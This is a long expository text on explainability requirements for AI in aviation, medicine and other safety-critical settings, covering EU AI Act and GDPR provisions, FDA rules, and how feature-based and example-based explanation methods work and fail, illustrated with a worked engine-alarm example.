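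Many systems will not have to meet Articles 13 and 14 even after those articles take effect. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A diagnostic device that first went on sale in July 2028 could be sold to thousands of hospitals without ever having to meet the two articles. However, high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if they were already on sale.

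The Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, so the two articles do not apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules. The European Union extended that obligation to more parts of aviation law in July 2026. It also moved machinery to a similar arrangement, and the Commission must add corresponding safety requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

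### A right to have a decision explained

Article 86 gives affected persons a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a significant decision about them. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only if they consider that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

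The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and it excludes one group of these, the safety components of critical infrastructure. Someone whom a hospital's triage software placed low in an emergency queue might have a claim, but a household that lost power because a grid controller malfunctioned would not. The exclusion makes some sense, since a power cut is rarely a decision about one person, but the Act's only individual right to an explanation therefore does not apply to much of the infrastructure on which lives depend.

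Article 86's start date is unclear, and a court may have to settle it. The 2026 amendment delayed three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on its face it has applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But the delayed sections include the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody yet has a right to an explanation under Article 86. The exemption for systems already on the market strengthens that argument.

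The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a related right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain decisions made solely by automated means. In case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claimed that its method was a trade secret, it would have to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

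The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful as well as clear. A plausible story about why people like the customer tend to miss payments would not be enough. The ruling does not set a condition for approval, but it could work like one, because a company that cannot produce such an explanation takes a legal risk whenever it lets the model decide. Its reach in critical systems is limited because the rule covers only solely automated decisions about people. That excludes decisions about engines, and the rule usually does not apply when a clinician makes a genuine decision of their own.

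### US clinical software

US law takes a different approach to software that advises clinicians. Under an amendment that Congress passed in 2016, such software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
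3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this test in non-binding guidance, which it revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose, intended patients and inputs, and by describing in plain language the underlying method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The software should also alert the clinician when patient information is missing or unusual. The FDA thinks software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, because a clinician would have no time to review anything.

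The 2026 revision loosened another part of the test. FDA had treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The recommended information mostly describes the system in general. A clinician might learn that a neural network was trained on 40,000 patients and was right 87% of the time, but not why it reached its conclusion about a particular patient. That probably doesn't allow anyone to review the basis of a recommendation. If the software cited a published guideline and the patient's test results, the clinician could check both.

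Software that fails the test can still be sold, but it is regulated as a medical device. The developer has to satisfy FDA that it is safe and effective or, for many products, substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The ventilator network that Jia and colleagues studied would probably have to meet this requirement, because it analyses readings from monitoring equipment. In effect, the law lets some developers choose between making their software's advice reviewable and submitting evidence to FDA. An opaque model can therefore reach the market if the evidence is good enough.

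### What a developer would have to explain

If the developer of an opaque network had to satisfy each text, it would face quite different demands.

| Text | Legal force | Explanation of the model | Information about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, unless EASA applies it through special conditions | Documented methods for explaining the model or its outputs | Confidence levels, monitoring and records |
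| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No particular method, but enough transparency to interpret outputs | Accuracy, limitations, risks and means of oversight |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Binding, with an unclear practical start | The main elements of a decision, but not necessarily the model's reasoning | The system's role in the decision |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Binding now | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Enough context to make that account intelligible |
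| US clinical software test | Binding, but decides only whether device rules apply | The basis of each recommendation, which FDA's guidance interprets loosely | Purpose, inputs, data and validation |

Only EASA's paper asks developers for methods of explaining a model to the engineers and certifiers who examine it before approval. The GDPR ruling is stricter about whether the explanation is true, but it protects people already affected by an automated decision.

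## How do feature-based explanations work?

The numbers in a feature-based explanation are called attributions. For the engine alarm (V = 1, T = 1, P = 0), they would divide the score of 7 among vibration, temperature and oil pressure. Even here, dividing the score is difficult because the formula's last term, 2VT, depends on vibration and temperature together, so someone has to decide how to split it. Also, a reading's contribution can only be measured relative to another reading that the engine might have had.

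### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. To apply the rule to a model, an analyst picks a baseline, which is a reference input for measuring each feature's contribution. The analyst changes the features from their baseline values to their actual values, one at a time, and records how much each change affects the output. These effects can depend on the order of the changes, so the analyst averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

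Suppose the baseline is 0 for all three readings. If vibration goes up to 1 before temperature does, it adds 3 points. If it goes up after temperature, it adds 5, because the joint term then contributes its 2 points. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so vibration's Shapley value is the average, 4. Temperature adds 2 points if it goes up before vibration and 4 if it goes up after, so its value is 3. Oil pressure gets 0 because it is already at its baseline. The three values sum to the full score of 7.

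For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

S is a set of features that have already moved, |S| is the number of features in it, and f(S) is the output at that stage. The sum runs over every set that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S move before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions sum to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

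Calculating Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The ventilator network that Jia and colleagues studied has 25 inputs, which form more than 33 million sets. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method estimates the values from a sample of the sets. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other records, typically from the training data, and averages the results.

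### The choice of baseline

Now suppose the baseline is 0.5 for every reading. The baseline engine scores 3.5, which leaves only 3.5 points to share out. Raising vibration from 0.5 to 1 adds 2 points if temperature is still at 0.5 and 2.5 if it is already at 1, so vibration gets the average, 2.25. Temperature gets 1.75, and oil pressure gets −0.5 because the actual engine has lost less pressure than the baseline engine.

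Both sets of values are correct. The first compares this engine with one whose readings are all 0, and the second with one whose readings are all in the middle of the scale. A pilot who saw only the first set might conclude that oil pressure had no bearing on the alarm, while one who saw only the second might take it as a reassuring sign.

The mathematics does not determine which baseline to use. Someone comparing this engine with a healthy one should probably use typical readings from healthy engines, which will not be 0 because every running engine vibrates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sorts the main methods by such choices, including how they define an absent feature, and offers a checklist for reporting them. A certifier can do very little with an attribution if nobody recorded its baseline.

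### Correlated features

Calculating the alarm's Shapley values requires scoring an engine that shakes violently while cold. If vibration and temperature nearly always rise together, the training data may contain no such engine. This is harmless if the model is a known formula, but a neural network's output may be arbitrary for an input unlike its training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suspect that such inputs can distort Shapley values.

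The analyst can instead fill each gap with values that are plausible given the known readings. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, although their practical approximations mostly treat features as independent. Basing the filled-in values on the known readings can give credit to features that the model never uses. Suppose the engine has a second thermometer that always shows the same temperature as the first, but the alarm does not use it. Either reading can be inferred from the other, so the two thermometers get equal credit.

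Retraining a model can also change how its features are ranked. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. The proof, which they checked by computer, assumes that training can produce models that perform about equally well but rank two correlated features in opposite orders. If the two features are interchangeable, their order flips in half of all retrainings. SHAP rankings were unstable on 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

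Caraker and colleagues analysed an idealised form of gradient boosting, a common method that builds many small decision trees in sequence. They found that when two features are correlated, the one the first tree happens to use ends up with 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is more than five times as much.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP values. The order of the features then flips less than 1% of the time, but interchangeable features are tied. The average is useful to a developer who wants to know what the data support, but less useful to a certifier, because the aircraft will carry only one of those models.

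### Local surrogate models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach with LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case. It has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make altered copies by removing parts at random, and run the model on each copy.
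3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear formula to the model's outputs, using only a few of the parts and letting the closer copies count for more.

The numbers in the fitted formula are the explanation. For the engine alarm, removing a reading could mean setting it to 0. The score is then 0 with neither reading, 3 with vibration alone, 2 with temperature alone and 7 with both. No linear formula matches all four scores. If the four copies count equally, the best fit gives vibration 4 and temperature 3, the same as the Shapley values, although it predicts a score of 6.5 instead of 7 when both readings are present. If each removed reading halves a copy's weight, the numbers rise to about 4.3 and 3.3. The faster the weights shrink with each removal, the closer the numbers get to 5 and 4.

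The result therefore depends on what the analyst counts as close. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb, and they derive weights for which the same kind of fit gives exact Shapley values.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no single patch of the image can explain the label. And if the model's output is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear formula will be faithful to it. LIME also removes parts of the input at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

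### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For vibration, the alarm's gradient is 3 + 2T, which is 5 in this case. For temperature it is 2 + 2V, or 4, and for oil pressure it is 1. LIME approaches the first two values when only the closest copies count.

Gradients and Shapley values give different results for oil pressure. With a baseline of 0, its Shapley value is 0 because the pressure has not dropped and so has added nothing to the score, but its gradient is 1 because any drop would raise the score.

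| Calculation | V | T | P | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | How much did each reading add, compared with an engine whose readings are all 0? |
| Shapley values, baseline 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.75 | −0.5 | How much did each reading add, compared with an engine whose readings are all 0.5? |
| Gradients | 5 | 4 | 1 | How fast would the score change if this reading changed slightly? |

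Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to image classifiers. They calculated how sensitive the score for a class was to each pixel, then drew the results as a saliency map. The calculation is fast because it takes a single backward pass through the network.

Gradients fail as explanations where an output levels off. The alarm's decision, unlike its score, is either on or off. At a score of 7, a slight change in any reading leaves the alarm on, so all three gradients of the decision are 0, even though the readings set it off.

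Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with this. The method follows a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Integrated gradients sum to the difference between the two outputs, as Shapley values do. For the alarm's score with a baseline of 0, both methods give 4, 3 and 0. But they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, whereas Shapley values split it equally. The researchers concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

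The researchers who introduced integrated gradients argued that they are the only method of their type that treats interchangeable features alike. Others have since found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves uniqueness under other sets of conditions. Such a proof helps a certifier only if the certifier cares about those conditions.

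### Grad-CAM

Maps of single pixels are often speckled and hard to read. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work instead with a late layer of the network. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, this layer consists of many small grids. Each grid, or feature map, records where in the image the network has detected some pattern. Suppose that a network inspects photographs of turbine blades for cracks. Grad-CAM would explain its "crack" score as follows:

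1. Calculate the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every grid.
2. Average the gradients within each grid k to get a weight αₖ, which indicates how much that pattern matters to the score.
3. Multiply each grid Aₖ by its weight, add the grids together and replace negative totals with 0.

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The third step keeps only the regions that count in favour of a crack. The map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, so it could show which part of a blade contains a hairline crack but could not trace the crack. It separates classes well, though. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers only the cat. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the saliency map that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. It gives sharper pictures, but those for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical.

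### Maps that survive random weights

An edge detector would highlight a crack without using the network at all, so a map that highlights the crack can look convincing without explaining the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned remained. If a map explains the trained network, it should change as the weights are replaced.

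Randomising the network's weights changed the pictures produced by plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but those from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same. With integrated gradients, the pixels that counted for or against a class changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the difference.

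Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between saliency maps for trained and random networks to the choice of images. If a picture contains a single centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, and similar maps would then be accurate for both networks. They trained a network on pairs of images, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one image determined the right label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both images for a random one.

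In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues criticise this test. Maps of pure noise pass it easily because noise never resembles the original map. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. When they instead blurred parts of the image and observed how the network's output changed, guided backpropagation identified the influential regions better than plain or integrated gradients did.

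These replies give reasons not to dismiss guided backpropagation outright, but intact lower layers cannot explain why its maps barely changed once every layer was random. Neither reply disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. It seems fair to treat failing the randomization test as a warning that needs an explanation, and passing it as weak evidence that a method is faithful. This also applies to newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image network built so that people can see how much each patch contributes. Its maps change greatly when the weights do, which shows that they depend on the model but does not establish that they are faithful.

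### Disagreement between methods

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations conflict. The interviewees minded if two methods gave different top features, ranked them differently or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the result, but few minded if only the importance scores differed.

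Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large patches, but the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, were almost uncorrelated.

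When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to choose. In the engine alarm example, Shapley values and gradients conflict over oil pressure because they answer different questions, so the practitioner should choose between them by first deciding which question matters. That won't settle every conflict, since two methods can also give different estimates of the same quantity.

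*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training is poor evidence that either explanation is faithful.

### What the impossibility results prove

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods, those that are both "complete" and "linear", cannot support this use in general. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the actual output and the average baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

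Suppose someone sees only a feature's attribution and wants to know whether raising the feature slightly would raise the output. According to the theorem, no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing. The theorem mainly assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range of values in question, and that the model comes from a class rich enough to include functions made of straight segments. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption.

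Two alarms that use only temperature show why the theorem holds. The first has a score of 5T. The second has a score that climbs from 0 at T = 0 to 6 at T = 0.6, then falls by 1 point for every further 0.1. At T = 0.8 both score 4, and with a baseline of 0 both attribute 4 points to temperature. A slightly higher temperature would raise the first score and lower the second. The attribution depends on the total change from the baseline, which does not show whether the score is rising or falling at T = 0.8.

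The guarantee covers only the worst case, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether attributions could show which way an output would move and whether it was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

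They propose instead changing the feature and running the model again. An engineer who set the alarm's oil-pressure drop to 0.1 would see the score rise to 7.1. They calculate that, for a model that has ten features and whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases in which the output is sensitive to small changes, with no false positives.

SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model, as Caraker and colleagues stress, even though their own theorem is equally unfavorable to SHAP. The mistake is in what people infer from those values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results. A pilot using the same reasoning would wrongly conclude that the engine alarm ignores oil pressure.

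### What a reader can conclude

If an analyst calculates Shapley values exactly against a fixed baseline, or uses integrated gradients, a feature that the model ignores always gets 0, so any other attribution proves that the model uses the feature. If the explanation of an alarm gave 2 points to the engine's serial number, for example, the developer would know that something was wrong. This does not hold for versions of SHAP that fill gaps with plausible values, because they can give points to the unused thermometer.

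An attribution of 0 does not prove that a model ignores an input, and two models with the same correct attributions can differ in ways that matter for safety. Suppose a second alarm has the score 4V + 3T + P and the same threshold of 5. In the case above it also scores 7, and with a baseline of 0 its Shapley values are also 4, 3 and 0, so a certifier who saw only the attributions could not tell the two alarms apart. But if the temperature sensor fails and reads 0, the second alarm can still sound when vibration and the drop in oil pressure are both at their maximum, whereas the original cannot.

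## How do example-based explanations work?

An example-based explanation presents cases, such as records of earlier engine alarms. A mechanic might learn from these records what is wrong with the engine, because someone inspected the earlier engines and wrote down what they found. The attributions for the alarm (4 for vibration, 3 for temperature and 0 for oil pressure) don't identify the fault. The methods for choosing cases are used to answer quite different questions.

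| Method | Question it answers | Does the choice of cases depend on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest past cases | Which recorded cases are most like this one? | Only if the measure of likeness uses the model |
| Prototypes and criticisms | What is typical in the data, and what do the typical cases leave out? | Usually not |
| Networks with built-in prototypes | Which learned examples did the network compare this image with? | Yes |
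| Influence functions | Which training cases pushed the model towards this output? | Yes |

### Nearest past cases

Suppose that an airline has records of three engines that set off the alarm:

| Engine | V | T | P | What mechanics found | Distance from the present case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | Bearing wear | 0.10 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Faulty sensor | 0.22 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | Bearing wear | 0.32 |

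The last column gives the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For B, that is √(0² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22.

A mechanic who sees this table would suspect the bearing but might test the sensors before taking the engine apart. Attributions could not have prompted that test, because engine B scored 6.3, well above the threshold of 5, and the formula contains nothing that would identify the alarm as false. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often a faulty sensor causes the alarm.

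*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) cites user studies in which people generally found similar cases more convincing than other explanations. That is a reason for caution, because this search never used the alarm's formula, so its results describe the airline's records and show almost nothing about how the alarm works. Raising the threshold to 7.5 would silence the alarm, but the search would still return the same three engines in the same order.

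### What counts as near

Euclidean distance treats a 0.1 difference in vibration as equal to a 0.1 difference in oil pressure. An analyst who thinks vibration matters more might triple the vibration differences before calculating the distance. Engine A is then 0.30 away and B is still 0.22 away, so B, the engine with the faulty sensor, comes first. Tripling the temperature differences instead puts B last, at 0.61, behind C at 0.42.

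Developers can include the model in the search by taking the weights from it. With a neural network, they can also compare the activity that two cases produce in the last hidden layer, just before the output. A third approach compares the cases' attributions. With Shapley values and a baseline of 0, the three engines stay in their original order, at distances of 0.41, 0.64 and 1.39. But any doubt about whether the attributions are faithful also applies to this approach. Poché and colleagues find no agreement in the literature on which measure is best.

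Even a good similarity measure doesn't show people why two cases are alike. A mechanic could assume that a past engine matches because it ran hot, when the measure relied mostly on vibration. The nearest case may also differ a lot from the present one if the records contain few similar cases, so the display should include the distance between them. And the model may have given the retrieved case a different output, which would confuse anyone who took that case as support for the present output.

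### Prototypes and criticisms

A developer with 100,000 engine records needs an overview of them before looking at any single alarm. Prototypes, which are real cases chosen to represent many others, can provide this overview. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough, partly because people over-generalise from typical cases. Their method, MMD-critic, adds criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

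MMD-critic starts with a similarity function that equals 1 for identical cases and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. It picks prototypes one at a time, favouring cases that resemble many others but not the prototypes it already has. It then calculates a number for every remaining case x:

f(x) = (average similarity of x to all cases) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

A large positive value means that the prototypes under-represent cases like x, and a large negative value means that they over-represent them. The method selects the cases with the largest values in either direction as criticisms, using an extra term to favour variety.

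With the three engines, if the similarity of two engines at distance d is e^(−10d²) and there is room for one prototype, the method picks A, which lies between the other two. The value of f is then about 0.08 for B and 0.04 for C, so B is the criticism. The method therefore presents the faulty sensor alongside the typical worn bearing using only the readings, not the mechanics' findings, though with so few engines this is partly luck.

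Prototypes and criticisms don't explain a model by themselves, but *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) suggests using them to examine how a model behaves on typical and atypical cases. They can also hint at shortcuts a model may have learned. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applies MMD-critic to CIFAR, a standard collection of small images, and finds many aeroplanes on white backgrounds among the criticisms. This suggests that most aeroplanes in the collection appear against the sky, so a developer would know to test whether a model recognises one on the ground.

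The evidence that criticisms help people is thin. In a pilot study, participants assigned animal photographs to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen examples. Kim and colleagues report four participants in the paper and three in their slides. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a journal club, listed this among the open questions. With so few people, the gap between 87.5% and 75% could easily be due to chance.

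### Networks that compare parts

All of these cases come from a search outside the model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, instead built the comparison into an image classifier called ProtoPNet. They trained it to identify 200 species of bird, with ten prototypes for each species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. An ordinary convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers describing each patch.
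2. The network measures the distance d between each patch and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The score rises as the distance shrinks.
3. It keeps each prototype's highest score anywhere in the photograph.
4. It multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

During training, the developers replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training photograph of the same species, so a user can look at it. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity score of 6.499 with a prototypical head of that species, and its wing scored 4.392 with a prototypical wing. The model used these comparisons to reach its answer, whereas a post-hoc method might have found plausible matches that the model never used.

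Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version's accuracy with that of the original network. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points and rose for two of the six. The usual trade-off between accuracy and readability was therefore small on this task.

However, users can follow only the last steps. The distances are calculated from the outputs of an ordinary opaque network, so a user can see that one wing matched another without knowing whether colour or shape made them match. Poché and colleagues describe a later method that tests this by altering the image's hue or shape and measuring how much the similarity score changes. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) reports versions of ProtoPNet for chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease, but warns that noise and JPEG compression can corrupt the scores. In a turbine-blade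 inspection system, changing the camera could therefore change which old cracks a new crack appears to match.

### Influence functions

A similar case need not have had any effect on the model. If engineers chose the alarm's weights by hand, engines A, B and C had none at all. To find the training cases that did shape an output, a developer could remove each one in turn and retrain, but this would take far too long for most models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. They calculate what would happen if a training case z counted very slightly more:

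I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z_test is the case to explain and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on a case. The formula has three parts:

- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss on the training case with respect to the model's weights. It measures how hard the case pulls on the weights, and in which direction. A case that the model already fits well pulls weakly.
- **H⁻¹** accounts for the resistance of the other training cases. H, the Hessian, records how sharply the average loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse damps changes that would cost the other cases a lot and lets through changes that would cost them little.
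- **∇L(z_test)** converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in the error on the case to explain.

The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Removing z from n training cases changes the error on z_test by roughly −I/n. If I is negative, the training case was helpful, and removing it would increase the error. Some papers reverse the sign, including *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), so readers have to check which convention a paper uses.

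The error in this approximation is easy to calculate for a model that predicts every engine's vibration as the average of the three recorded readings, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.7, which is about 0.867. If the loss is half the squared error, H equals 1, and the formula estimates that removing engine C would raise the prediction by (0.867 − 0.7)/3 ≈ 0.056. The true rise is 0.083. The estimate is too low because it divides by n instead of n − 1, so with 1,000 engines it would be off by only 0.1%.

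Influential training examples can look nothing like the case they influenced. When Koh and Liang trained a network to tell dogs from fish, some of the images that most helped it recognise one fish were photographs of dogs. In another test, a handwritten 7 reduced a model's confidence that a second 7 was a 7, because the model treated the two images as very different.

Their hospital example shows why a developer might want this information. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who were not, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then misjudged many children in the test data. The cause was not obvious from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature for being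 a child. But for one misjudged child, the influence scores of the four training children were 30 to 40 times as large as the next patient's. A developer could use these scores to identify which records to question, although here the researchers had planted the fault themselves.

### Why influence estimates are fragile

The formula assumes that training has found the single best set of weights and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. The hospital model meets these conditions, but deep networks generally do not. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects in a network that had not finished training. But that network had only 2,616 weights, and Poché and colleagues cite later work that found the estimates fragile in deep networks.

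They also cite a reply arguing that influence functions approximate something other than the effect of removing a case and retraining, but are still useful for explaining models. Influence functions may be good enough for a developer who wants a list of suspicious records to check. An accident investigator who wants to say that a model would not have failed without a certain record should retrain the model without it, because that is a claim about the result of retraining.

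Faults that come from many records are harder to trace. If every faulty engine in the training data came from a hot country, removing one of them would change the model very little, because it would learn the same shortcut from hundreds of others. Removing the whole group could change the model's weights a lot. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) warn that the usual estimate of this change can be inaccurate. They propose a more elaborate formula that improved the estimates for linear models, although Poché and colleagues report that Basu and colleagues thought it probably impractical for deep networks.

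Some methods avoid these assumptions by replaying training from saved copies of the weights. An investigator can use these methods after an accident only if the developer kept those copies. Tracing a large language model's outputs to its training text is even harder because of the model's size.

### Adjusting a past case towards the present one

Estate agents often value a house by taking the sale price of a similar one and adjusting it for differences in size or condition. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to examples that are not close enough to the present case. The method changes a past case into the present one in small steps, preferably one feature at a time, and shows how much each step changes the model's estimate.

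For the engine alarm, the steps from engine C would be:

| Step | V | T | P | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine C as recorded | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 5.16 | |
| Raise vibration | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 6.60 | +1.44 |
| Raise temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 7.00 | +0.40 |

A single adjustment based on the gradients at engine C would reach only 6.94, because it would miss how vibration and temperature reinforce each other. The error would be larger for a model with sharper curves. Zhang and colleagues train each path to follow the model's predictions and penalise paths that change too many features, return to the same feature, reverse direction or take uneven steps. These penalties make the path easier to read but somewhat less faithful to the model.

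They compared the method with three alternatives: unadjusted examples, a straight-line formula fitted to the examples, and examples adjusted with LIME. On house prices, the step-by-step method came closest both to the model's predictions and to the true prices. They then recruited 330 people online to estimate house prices or salaries. Each person used one of the four methods, saw between one and four examples at a time, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. People with step-by-step adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three groups, which did about equally well. Two examples worked better than one, but errors rose again between three and four.

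This does not show that the participants understood the model better. The interface displayed an estimate based on the adjusted examples, so people could do well by copying a more accurate number. In an earlier study with 25 students, one participant just followed that estimate, and another stopped opening the detailed steps after a few cases.

Users who do read the steps can find good reason to doubt an estimate. In one example from the interface, being 0.05 miles closer to the city centre added $44,800 to the price of a house, which looks implausible.

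One of the five property professionals Zhang and colleagues interviewed objected that the houses in the intermediate steps have no real market price. The problem is worse for the engine. The method can adjust engine C's score from 5.16 to 7, but not the mechanics' finding, which was bearing wear in an engine with a vibration of 0.7. Nobody has inspected the imaginary engines between that one and the present case.

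### Real records and privacy

An explanation that shows a clinician similar patients reveals those patients' medical records. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviewed 57 articles and found that explanations that reveal data points can breach privacy. Attackers can also exploit explanations indirectly. Researchers have used them to work out whether a record was in the training data, infer sensitive facts about individuals and reconstruct a training set.

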